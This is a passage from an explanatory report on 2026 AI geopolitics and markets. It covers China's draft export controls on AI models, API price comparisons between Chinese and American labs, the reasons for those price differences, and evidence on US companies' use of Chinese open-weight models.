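Charging for a model also makes it easier for the US government to regulate, which Interconnected sums up as "With revenue comes regulability." When an American cloud company could just download a Kimi model and run it, the government had no obvious transaction to block. Now there is a contract with a Chinese company, and the government has established powers over contracts.

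### The talks of June and July

China's commerce ministry was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described the ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of the three unnamed sources said participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear when or whether they would take effect. One source said officials had also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI startups.

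Reuters could not learn how the limits would work, but it pointed to a discussion among Chinese legal experts in May. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their proposal, which had three tiers:

1. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice.
2. More advanced technology would go through a security review.
3. Developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only inside China.

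This was the experts' suggestion, and there is no sign that the ministry adopted it.

Two of the sources said officials feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. Mythos also showed officials how capable a model a Chinese lab might soon give away. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) pointed out that if a Chinese lab published a model that strong, American hackers without access to Mythos could use it to attack China or other countries, and attacks on other countries would cause diplomatic trouble for Beijing. The danger was still hypothetical in July, two months before Zhipu's open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

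Trivium also explains that the ministry needed new rules because China had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release or deciding who could use it. Washington had just shown with Anthropic's models that it could do both, and Trivium thinks Beijing wanted a similar ability. But Chinese models had become popular abroad because they were cheap and good enough, and cutting off all new releases could end that popularity. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the same conflict between spreading Chinese AI and containing its dangers.

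Beijing acted sooner to keep people and companies in China. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, and authorities investigated whether startups that moved abroad had broken export laws. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies whose leading AI staff need permission to travel abroad. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is grade 3 evidence. A later account of the ministry's consultations, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, reported that officials wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring top startups and limit transfers of important training data.

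These measures concern things that a competitor can take away from China, but a lab still has its published weights after others copy them.

### What Beijing proposed in October

The talks led to a public draft on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Public comment closed on 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have published a final version by early December, so the export limits are still a proposal.

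The draft would ban some exports, including technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The state-run newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Other technologies, including AI-assisted search for software flaws, would be restricted, meaning exporters would need a licence.

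For most developers abroad, it matters more how they get the model. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported the commerce ministry's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua:

- Foreign customers could use even a restricted model through an API, website or app, because the ministry doesn't count this as exporting the model. The same goes for lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.
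- A lab that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence. It could get one automatically in lower-risk cases, such as when it uses its own overseas cloud.
- A lab that publishes AI technology as open source would also get an automatic licence, more or less as soon as it files.
- Technology that is already public would be outside the controls.

This is much milder than the experts' third tier. The ministry's spokesperson said in a published Q&A, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that the ministry had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. It may have decided that the labs' foreign business was worth protecting, though it didn't disclose what the companies had said.

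Still, even an automatic licence would give Beijing part of the control it lacked in July. A lab would have to tell the government before publishing a covered technology, so officials could ask for a delay. The ministry could also later stop approving some kinds of model automatically. The ministry's explanation leaves unclear how it would treat a general-purpose model that is very good at finding software flaws, which is the case that first worried officials.

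The registration rule is already in force. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The company decides whether its technology is on the list. It must name the recipient and the destination country and estimate the value of the deal. These requirements suit contracts, but they make little sense for a file that anyone can download.

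*China won't stop its AI from going global* reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax nevertheless registered for both open release and overseas licensing. Their example suggests that other labs will seek the ministry's clearance before publishing weights. It also suggests that clearance is quick, at least for two well-known companies in the first week of a new system that state media wanted to present as harmless.

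Moonshot's new licence could also matter because its agreements with foreign cloud companies are a form of overseas licensing, which companies have to register. K3 should be exempt because it was public before October. If the next Kimi model uses listed technology, both governments could regulate the agreements covering it.

### What a cut-off would change

If Beijing forbade a lab to publish new weights, a product already running on one of the lab's downloaded models would keep working, whether the company offering the product hosted the model itself or rented it from a cloud provider outside China. Developers could also keep modifying the old model and sharing the results.

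Users would lose the next version and any corrections in it, and they would fall further behind each month. In December 2025 the two highest-scoring open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, were Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. By July 2026 Zhipu had reached GLM-5.2 and Moonshot had reached K3, so a developer cut off in December would have been a generation behind in seven months. A developer whose model only sorts customer emails might not care, but one selling a coding assistant would soon have competitors with a better product.

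The lab's own API would probably remain open, since the October draft does not restrict API access. But companies that self-host a Chinese model often do so to avoid sending data to a Chinese company. A cut-off would leave them with only the API, which they had already rejected. They would also have few equally good models to switch to, because four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese, by BOFIT's count.

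A complete ban looks unlikely while the ministry is offering automatic licences. Slower and more selective releases seem more likely. A lab might publish its mid-sized models promptly but hold back its flagship for a few months or offer it only on its own cloud, without saying whether it did so to satisfy the ministry or its shareholders. Alibaba already sells its top Qwen model through its own cloud instead of publishing the weights, though no order or official request to do so is publicly known.

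## What models cost and whether politics moves the price

In June 2026, Chinese models had a clear price advantage. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.435 and $0.87. Six months later, that advantage is much less consistent. Moonshot AI charges the same for its flagship as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their mid-range models, and OpenAI sells a small model for less than Z.ai charges for its newest one.

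### Prices in December 2026

Most of the prices below come from the labs' own pages: OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, Google Cloud, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The Kimi prices are from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). The prices for Z.ai's GLM models are what Cloudflare, an American company, charges to run them on its own machines. OpenAI lists Terra and Luna only at a half-price rate called Flex, so the table doubles those prices.

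Cached input is text the lab has recently processed and can reuse. The "example month" is the monthly bill for an application that sends 1 billion input tokens and receives 200 million output tokens, with nothing cached.

| Model | Lab | Input | Cached input | Output | Example month | Date of price (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $16,000 | November |
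| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $16,000 | 21 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $8,000 | Early October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $8,000 | 1 December |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $4,000 | 21 November |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $4,000 | Early October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $4,000 | 25 November |
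| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $2,280 | Autumn |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | $1 | $0.05 | $5 | $2,000 | 21 November |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek (China) | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $1,056 | September |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek (China) | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 | $352 | September |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai (China) | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $250 | August |
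| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $200 | 21 November |

DeepSeek doubles its prices on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, which are office hours in China. An American company working a normal day therefore pays the lower rate, while a European one pays the higher rate for part of the morning. Google's promotion halved the price of Argon until 30 November, so existing customers' bills have just doubled.

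### The bill for one application

The example monthly bill is 1,000 times the input price plus 200 times the output price. At its June launch prices of $5 for input and $30 for output, GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost $11,000 a month, made up of $5,000 for input and $6,000 for output. At the launch prices given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the mid-sized Terra would have cost $5,500 and the small Luna $2,200. GLM-5.3-Flash costs $250.

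The Chinese discount on a near-frontier model that summer was a bit under half, which is worth having but far smaller than the 44-to-1 price gap between Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. That gap compares the best model in Sol's family with the small version of GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 was much closer to Sol in quality, and it cost $6,000 at the $3 and $15 that Moonshot AI charged in July. The timing also differs, because Z.ai announced its price only in late August, and by then Luna's bill had fallen to $440.

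Repeating the exercise in December gives a cost of $4,000 for GPT-6.2 Sol and $200 for GPT-6 Luna. The Chinese model is no longer the cheapest of the four, and Sol now costs the same as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

The benefit of paying more for a model varies a lot by task. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's tests, Fable scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 45.5% for Opus, a gain that hardly seems worth twice the price. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, Fable scored 41.3% against 21.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which also costs half as much as Fable, beat it on a test of business workflows. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include any Chinese models, so it doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro is as good as Opus and Gemini, which cost the same.

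### Why the list price misleads

Labs split text into tokens in different ways, and a lab can change its method between versions. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude models since version 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Sonnet 4.6 and charges $2 for Sonnet 5.5, a third less per token. But text that used to make a million tokens now makes about 1.3 million and costs about $2.60, so the price of the same input fell by only about 13%.

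Models also differ in how many tokens they produce, and labs generally bill step-by-step reasoning as output. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about a third as many tokens as Mythos Preview for a similar result on ExploitBench, so its output bill there would have been smaller even at twice Mythos Preview's price per token.

Caching lowers bills. Most applications repeatedly send the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the earlier part of a conversation, and labs charge far less for text they have just processed. Suppose 80% of the input in the example is repeated text. GPT-6.2 Sol then costs $80 for the cached input, $400 for the rest of the input and $2,000 for output, a total of $2,480 instead of $4,000. Sonnet 5.5 and K3.1 Pro both come to $2,560. These totals leave out the initial charge for storing the text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to keep text for five minutes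 and twice the normal price to keep it for an hour, so caching text that the application never sends again raises the bill.

Developers who can wait for their answers also pay less. Anthropic charges half its standard price for requests it can process in batches, and Moonshot charges 60% of its standard price, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*.

Then there are failures. Since 13 November Google has charged for answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request times out. Wrong answers are usually a bigger expense, because someone has to notice them and try again. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs *r* to find and clean up, then the average cost of a finished task is

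(*c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*) / *p*

assuming that the developer keeps trying until an attempt works and that each attempt has the same chance. Take an invented case with two models. One costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds half the time, and the other costs 4 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. If a person spends 50 cents' worth of time on each failure, a finished task costs 52 cents with the cheap model and 10 cents with the expensive one. If software can catch the failures for free, the cheap model wins, at 2 cents against about 4.4. Cheap models are therefore a much better bargain for work that a program can check, such as code with good tests.

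TechRepublic points out that the token bill also excludes engineering, monitoring, compliance review and the cost of changing models later. For a small application, these expenses can easily exceed every amount in the table.

### Why Chinese models have been cheaper

Design probably explains part of the price gap. DeepSeek R1, for example, used only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. But it's hard to tell how much of the gap this accounts for, since OpenAI doesn't disclose the size or architecture of its models and may well build them in a similar way.

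The evidence about margins is better. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) summarises DeepSeek's results for the first seven months of 2026, which The Information reported in August. The API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, so DeepSeek spent about 17 cents to deliver each dollar of API revenue. The company as a whole still lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million yuan ($70.7 million). Its overall gross margin was only 44.6%, so its other services must have much lower margins than the API. Research, training and salaries presumably account for much of the loss.

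These figures predate DeepSeek's price increase. If they are right, even the old prices, which were far below OpenAI's, were several times the cost of running the models. That counts against the idea that DeepSeek was selling tokens below cost to drive out American rivals.

Cloudflare's prices also suggest that GLM-5.3-Flash is cheap to run. Cloudflare charges $0.15 and $0.50 for the model, the same as Z.ai, and an American host is unlikely to benefit from Chinese computing subsidies. Cloudflare could, however, be accepting a loss to attract customers. It also has no training costs to recover, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic.

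Chinese labs also compete with each other on price. In November 2025, Moonshot AI cut the input price of the fast version of Kimi K2 from $2.40 to $1.15 and its output price from $10 to $8 (Moonshot AI, 2025). By May 2026, Z.ai was offering three of its small models free through its API. Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, launched a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that summer (Fortune, 2026). Such a crowded market should keep prices down, though we can't tell from this by how much.

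The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party give more weight to state support. They may be partly right, since Z.ai has state investors, and cheap state-funded computing could make a lab's margins higher than they would be at commercial prices.

However, the support is uneven, since DeepSeek had little or no direct state backing when it released R1. Losses also don't prove that the state is paying, because investors may cover them. In August DeepSeek was seeking 50 billion yuan from investors, about 70 times what it had lost so far that year. Showing that subsidies explain low prices would require knowing how much support each lab received and how it spent the money, and nobody has published the figures needed to do that.

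If the American labs' accusations are correct, distillation could also affect prices, because a lab that learns from a rival model's answers avoids some research costs, though how much it saves is unknown. The lab then has less to recover from its customers. The finished model is cheaper to run only if distillation lets the lab get the same quality from a smaller model.

Low operating costs and competition are the best-documented causes of low prices. State money and distillation better explain how some labs can afford to keep training new models than why a million tokens costs 50 cents.

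### American price cuts

On 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that labs often wait months before cutting a new model's price, but OpenAI did it three weeks after the broad launch. Terra's new price of $2 and $12 was below K3's $3 and $15. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026) also made this comparison.

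OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency, citing "years of improvements" in how it builds and serves its models. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the company's low-level code and helped reduce the cost of serving models by 20%. The Decoder adds that another technique made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

A 20% saving closely matches the price cut to Terra but is far too small to explain the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI must have made other savings on Luna that it didn't specify, accepted a lower margin, or done both.

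Competition would explain accepting lower margins. Axios wrote that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that cost-conscious customers were switching to Moonshot and DeepSeek. American companies were also pushing prices down. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives, and a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* described SpaceXAI and Meta as squeezing the two market leaders. Willison pointed out that Luna had become cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and that its input price was a fifth of that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

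The cuts continued in the autumn. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the price of the models they replaced, according to Yotta Labs (2026). It had already cut GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 and $20, according to an OpenAI price list. Anthropic had launched Opus 5 in the summer at half the price of Fable 5, and in November it cut Fable's price from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40.

Anthropic had a good reason to do this that was unrelated to China. The payments company Ramp found that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens its business customers bought from Anthropic in July. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable's price had reached the most businesses would pay, because most of them won't buy the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

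OpenAI raised the price of its most capable tier when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 and $50, up from $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its launch. The price has since come down to $8 and $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices therefore fell fastest where Chinese and other American labs offered substitutes and rose where OpenAI thought no one else could sell an equivalent, a pattern that ordinary competition would produce.

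None of these companies publicly attributed a price change to a government's wishes. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to cut its prices, and the guess that it did so to help Washington compete with Chinese models would be a grade 4 claim. When the government intervened in the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI charged $5 and $30 during the limited preview and kept that price after the broad launch in July.

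### One-dollar offers to federal agencies

Government involvement is much easier to document when the government is the customer. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would give each agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic offered the same price to all three branches of government within a week, and Google then offered a price of 47 cents per agency.

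The timing suggests that politics helped. The AI Action Plan, released only a few weeks earlier, called for federal employees to have access to frontier models wherever useful in their work. The labs also had a lot to gain from the administration's goodwill.

But software suppliers often give very large customers the first year for almost nothing. Staff get used to the product, and the supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed. The House committees describe cheap Chinese models in much the same way, as easy to adopt and hard to replace.

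The offers applied to chat subscriptions for government staff, so developers paying by the token did not benefit. They also didn't win Anthropic much goodwill, since the administration ordered agencies to stop using its technology the following year.

### Chinese prices go up

While American labs were cutting their prices, some Chinese labs were raising theirs. Z.ai, for example, charged more for each new generation. Its *Pricing* page in May 2026 listed GLM-4.7 at $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.20 per million output tokens, GLM-5 at $1 and $3.20, and GLM-5.1 at $1.40 and $4.40. These are different models, so some of the increase presumably pays for better quality.

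DeepSeek's increase is harder to explain that way, because the models kept the same names. DeepSeek had charged $0.435 and $0.87 for V4 Pro, or $609 for the example month. By September the same usage cost $1,056 off-peak and $2,112 at peak times. V4 Flash went from $196 to $352 off-peak and $704 at peak. DeepSeek updated both models over the summer, but an update wouldn't normally triple a price.

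Chinese regulation is one possible cause of DeepSeek's price rise. Chinese law already forbids companies from selling below cost to drive out competitors. In July 2025, regulators proposed clearer criteria for enforcing this, as part of a campaign against price wars in industries such as electric cars and food delivery. But if DeepSeek's reported margins are right, it wasn't selling API access below its running costs, so the rule gave it little reason to charge more. DeepSeek's price list doesn't include a reason for the rise.

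A shortage of computing power is a more likely cause. Charging double during Chinese office hours makes sense for a company that can't easily serve everyone at those times, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new customers in July for the same reason. US chip controls contribute to this shortage, so American policy may well be raising the price of Chinese models. This is an inference, and growing demand could have produced a shortage without the controls.

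On 23 October, Moonshot replaced its flagship K3, which launched at $3 and $15, with K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10. But it plans to retire all its K2 models from its API by the end of December. Customers who paid $1.15 and $8 for fast K2 will have to move to a more expensive K3 model or find another company that hosts K2.

Hosting could also get more expensive. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue they earned from K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises. The talks were at an early stage. A cloud company that agreed would have to absorb the fee or pass it on to developers. Cloud companies could host most earlier open-weight models without paying their makers.

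### A surcharge for location

Government rules that require data to stay in a particular country raise prices slightly. Anthropic charges 10% more to process requests only in the United States. OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing on its recent models and for the version of its service that meets the federal FedRAMP standard. Google also charges 10% more for its Gemini 4 models when the customer chooses a region.

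For the example application, keeping the data in one region would raise the monthly bill for GPT-6.2 Sol from $4,000 to $4,400. Some customers choose local processing for other reasons, such as a promise to a client, so the law accounts for only part of what the labs collect from this surcharge.

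## How widely American developers use Chinese models, and why

American companies use Chinese models every day. Estimates of how much they use them range from a few percent, when measured by customers or dollars, to more than half, when measured by downloads or tokens.

### Downloads

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. These figures come from a summary of the site's March 2026 review of its activity (Hugging Face, 2026) in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Besides downloads, they looked at how many new models developers had derived from each country's releases and which models customers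 paid to run.

The 41% figure is a share of worldwide downloads of open models. GPT-6.2 and Claude can't be downloaded, so the figure leaves out most of what American businesses pay for. Two House committees cited it in their November report on American companies' use of Chinese models, but it doesn't show how many of the downloads were American.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because an engineer may try a model for an afternoon and delete it, while a company may download one once and run it for years.

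### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that gives developers access to models from dozens of labs through a single API. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the service between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Seven of the ten most used open-weight labs are Chinese, and they account for 83% of the tokens handled by open-weight models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

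These are worldwide totals, but the American figures are also high. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of token requests from the United States in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) summarises CNBC's finding that Chinese models had handled at least 30% of businesses' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%.

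OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, though. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put the service at only 1–2% of the world's token volume in February and noted that it attracts people who favour open models. Its share may be larger now, because its traffic has grown a lot since then. But big customers of OpenAI or Anthropic have little reason to use an intermediary, and OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market".

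Token counts also give a lot of weight to agents. An agent typically resends its instructions, files and earlier results at each step, so agent requests averaged 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for requests from people. In November agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, told Dataconomy that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". One company that uses a coding agent heavily with a Chinese model can therefore add more to the Chinese share of tokens than hundreds of people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question.

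Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. They handled only 22% of the tokens in late November, so if their share of spending was the same then, a closed-model token cost about ten times as much on average as an open-weight one.

### Businesses in Ramp's spending data

Ramp tracks what its business customers pay for AI. Nolan reported that 6.1% of those buying AI paid a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms rent out open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Ramp put Anthropic's share of the market at 43.5% and OpenAI's at 39.7%.

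The 6.1% figure isn't the share of businesses that use Chinese models, because some of the platforms' customers presumably run American open models and many users of Chinese models never pay a platform. Ramp's measure also counts a company that spends $50 the same as one that spends $5 million.

Free model downloads barely appear in spending data because there is no sale to record. A company that runs Qwen on rented servers pays for the servers, and its cloud bill looks much like any other. The table gives four examples of how the same company could look very different depending on the measure.

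| What the company does | Hugging Face downloads | OpenRouter tokens | In Ramp's 6.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads Qwen and runs it on rented servers for a year | One or a few | None | No |
| Runs a coding agent on a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter | None | Very many | Probably, if it is a Ramp customer |
| Fetches a Kimi model every night for automated tests | One each night | None | No |
| Buys a coding tool that another company built on a Chinese model | None | None | No |

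The House committees warned that figures from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run the models themselves. But the figures also leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which makes the Chinese share look too high. Nobody has measured both omissions, so it is unclear whether the figures overstate or understate the Chinese share overall.

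American businesses may be giving Chinese models a lot of cheap, repetitive work while still paying American labs for harder tasks, which would be consistent with the figures. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and Anthropic gained more ground among businesses in July than any other supplier. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to mix models. In *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026), he says a company could plausibly use an open model for one task and Claude for another.

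### How the House committees investigated

The best information about individual companies comes from a 50-page report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party released on 20 November 2026. The committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, in April, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three provided documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also reviewed the companies' written answers and records of their internal model evaluations.

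Beyond the three companies, the investigators consulted AI labs and cybersecurity executives, received classified briefings, and held private discussions with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. The select committee announced the results in *Joint Investigation Report* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), under a headline that accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

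### Airbnb

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One customised version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both run on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Airbnb has never paid a Chinese developer and has no commercial agreement with one.

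This is the sort of work where a cheap, adaptable model makes the most sense. At 250,000 summaries a day, a small saving on each one adds up. The summaries presumably follow a similar format, and an awkwardly worded one does little harm.

Airbnb's reasons are less clear from the public record. In July, Sataua listed Airbnb among companies experimenting with Chinese models to save on rising AI costs. Airbnb declined to comment on the report when CNBC asked, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

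### DoorDash

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so it could have spent as little as $125,000 on all 25, a tiny amount for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The true total may be much higher, but it can't be determined from the number of families.

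The estimate that replacement could take up to six months also applies to only one model, which DoorDash had built into a larger system. The company said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb has ever paid a Chinese developer.

DoorDash's reasons are the best documented of the three. In July its co-founder and chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said that a Moonshot AI model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost". The company didn't reply to CNBC's questions about the report.

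### Anysphere

Anysphere went furthest by putting a Chinese model inside a product it sells under its own name. It built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. Anysphere names Kimi as the starting point in its technical report, but the committees found that this became public only after an independent developer identified the model. A company that subscribed to Cursor before then could have been using Chinese technology without knowing it.

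The committees wrote that Anysphere, which makes Cursor, "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". The company hasn't announced a decision or a timetable, and neither Cursor nor its owner, SpaceX, replied to CNBC.

SpaceX bought Cursor in August, which may explain some of the caution. As a major federal contractor, SpaceX has more to lose from a dispute over Chinese technology than an independent startup. It also has its own AI business, so Anysphere may have commercial reasons to replace Kimi. Both explanations are inferences, since Anysphere has given only the geopolitical reason.

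Cursor also lost an American supplier because of the purchase. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to stop supplying models directly to Cursor on 12 November. If Anysphere drops Chinese models too, it will have fewer outside models to choose from, though Cursor's customers may still be able to connect their own OpenAI accounts for some features.

### What three cases can show

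The chairmen of the two committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are Republicans, and the report supports policies they want, including a national effort to build American open-weight models. Some of the report's evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check it. The AI labs the committees consulted compete with the Chinese developers.

All three companies already used Chinese models, so their cases can't show how common such use is. The committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 pages of the report, found no allegation in those pages that any of the companies had broken the law.

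The details about the companies are probably still reliable, because they come from the companies' own records and answers, and misleading a congressional inquiry can be a crime. The companies' forecasts and stated motives deserve more caution, because a company answering hostile questions about Chinese technology has an incentive to say that it could easily switch, as DoorDash did, or that it is considering a change, as Anysphere did.

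DoorDash's answer also complicates the committees' comparison with Huawei. If most uses of a Chinese model can move almost immediately, most won't need an expensive removal programme like the one for Huawei's equipment. The committees reply that software is harder to trace than a radio on a mobile phone tower, because developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. The Cursor case supports this point. But a company that can't identify a model has a different problem from one that can't afford to replace it, and the three cases contain better evidence of the first problem.

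### Why developers choose Chinese models

The committees concluded that developers were adopting Chinese models because of their low cost, customisability and near-frontier performance. Most of these advantages come from the models' open weights rather than their Chinese origin.

Price is the most discussed reason for using Chinese models. Sataua reported that the startup Lindy had dropped Anthropic's tools entirely for DeepSeek's V4 models. But price wasn't Fang's only reason, since he also thought Moonshot's model was better for DoorDash's purposes.

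Customisation can matter more than price when a company has specialised data. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into an in-house model for document-review tasks it previously ran on Claude. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, said companies didn't need ever-larger and more expensive models to get useful results. Harvey, a legal technology company backed by OpenAI, had customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before it trained its new model, Harvey Tenet, on top of Kimi K3. Harvey says Tenet outperformed Kimi K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. If that result holds up, the extra training produced an improvement that Harvey couldn't have got by renting a better model.

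Some companies mainly want control over their data. The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes this case for open weights in general, and Atalan told Sataua that a locally hosted model gives companies "relief" because everything stays on their own computer. He also warned that the computer could cost about $30,000, so a small business may find a closed model's API cheaper even if the open model is free.

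Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, warned that startups using Chinese models risk exposing their code and user data to foreign surveillance. This concern is serious for companies that send confidential requests to a Chinese lab's own service. It applies much less to Airbnb, whose Qwen models run in the United States, although Antani also worries about flaws in the models themselves.

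Developers who want open-weight models have few American options comparable in quality to Chinese ones. In the most recent independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face found that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026. Recent American releases from Thinking Machines Lab and Meta have generally not matched Kimi K3 in scale or popularity with developers.

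This makes it hard to say whether developers would stay with Chinese models if an equally good American one were available. Atalan thinks businesses will use a model that is "cheap and capable enough", wherever it comes from. If he is right, a better American open model could win back much of this work fairly quickly, especially where switching is as easy as DoorDash says.

### How buyers respond to price

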